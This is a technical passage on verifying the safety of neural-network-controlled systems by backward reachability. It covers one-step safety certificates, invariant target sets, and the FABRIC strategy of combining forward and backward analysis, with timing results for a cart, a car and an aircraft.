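One backprojection step is sometimes enough to prove safety over every horizon. If P̄₁ lies inside T, as DRIP's one-step set for the ground robot did, a system that starts outside T never enters it, because its last state before entering would have to be in P̄₁ and therefore already in T. The same holds if solving the LPs shows that P₁ is empty.

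In the one-variable loop, P̄₁ = [−0.857, 0.857] lies inside T = [−1, 1], so the first pass of BReach-LP is enough to determine the safety verdict, despite the slack in the bound. The backreachable box [−2, 2] does not lie inside T, so the analysis needs the network to reach this verdict.

In the quadrotor experiment with guided cells, the first of the six boxes also lay inside the target. Rober and colleagues point out that the computation could have stopped there. The certificate then has no time limit, but it still does not cover fast passes through the obstacle, because the target includes only low velocities.

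The longer paper proves a more general version, which also helps when the first box extends outside T. Suppose P̄₃ lies inside T. A state that enters T after four steps is in P₃ after one step, so it is already in T at that point and must have started in P₁. In the same way, P₅ lies inside P₂, P₆ lies inside P₃, and so on. If the starting set does not intersect T, P̄₁ or P̄₂, the system never enters T.

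Rober and colleagues call T an invariant set in this situation. The term can mislead, because the system can leave T but can't enter it from outside.

An implementation should compare the boxes with T itself. Finding P̄₅ inside P̄₄ is not enough for HyBReach-LP or ReBReach-LP, since P̄₅ may leave out states that move into P̄₄ but cannot continue to T. Comparing P̄₅ with P̄₄ is valid for BReach-LP because its P̄₅ contains every state that moves into P̄₄. If that P̄₅ lies inside P̄₄, it also contains P₆ and all the sets further back.

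### Meeting forward analysis halfway

Boxes loosen with every step in either direction. One can keep both chains short by running forward from the starting set for F steps and backward from the unsafe set for B steps. This is the idea of FABRIC, the combined strategy of Akinwande and colleagues. The system is safe over all F + B steps if two conditions hold:

- none of the forward sets for steps 0 to F meets the unsafe set;
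- the forward set at step F meets none of the B backward sets.

If a trajectory entered the unsafe set b steps after step F, its state at step F would lie in the b-th backward set, which the second condition rules out. Both chains must be over-approximations for this argument to hold.

Akinwande and colleagues expect F to be larger than B in most cases, because a backward step contains the forward problem and adds the search for the earlier state. They used at least three quarters of the steps for the forward part in every test, and leave the choice of the split to future work. For their smallest controllers, the times to verify that the system avoids the unsafe set were:

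| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,303 s | 292 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 6,980 s | 4,001 s |

On the cart, the backward steps take longer than the whole forward analysis. On the car, replacing the last three of 50 forward steps with backward steps makes verification more than four times faster, and more than seven times faster with the largest controller. The forward-only run also determines whether the system reaches its goal, an advantage that the table does not show. The combined strategy needs a second run for that, with under-approximations of the backward sets. For the aircraft, this run takes another 8,365 seconds, so forward analysis alone is the better choice for checking both safety and goal reaching.
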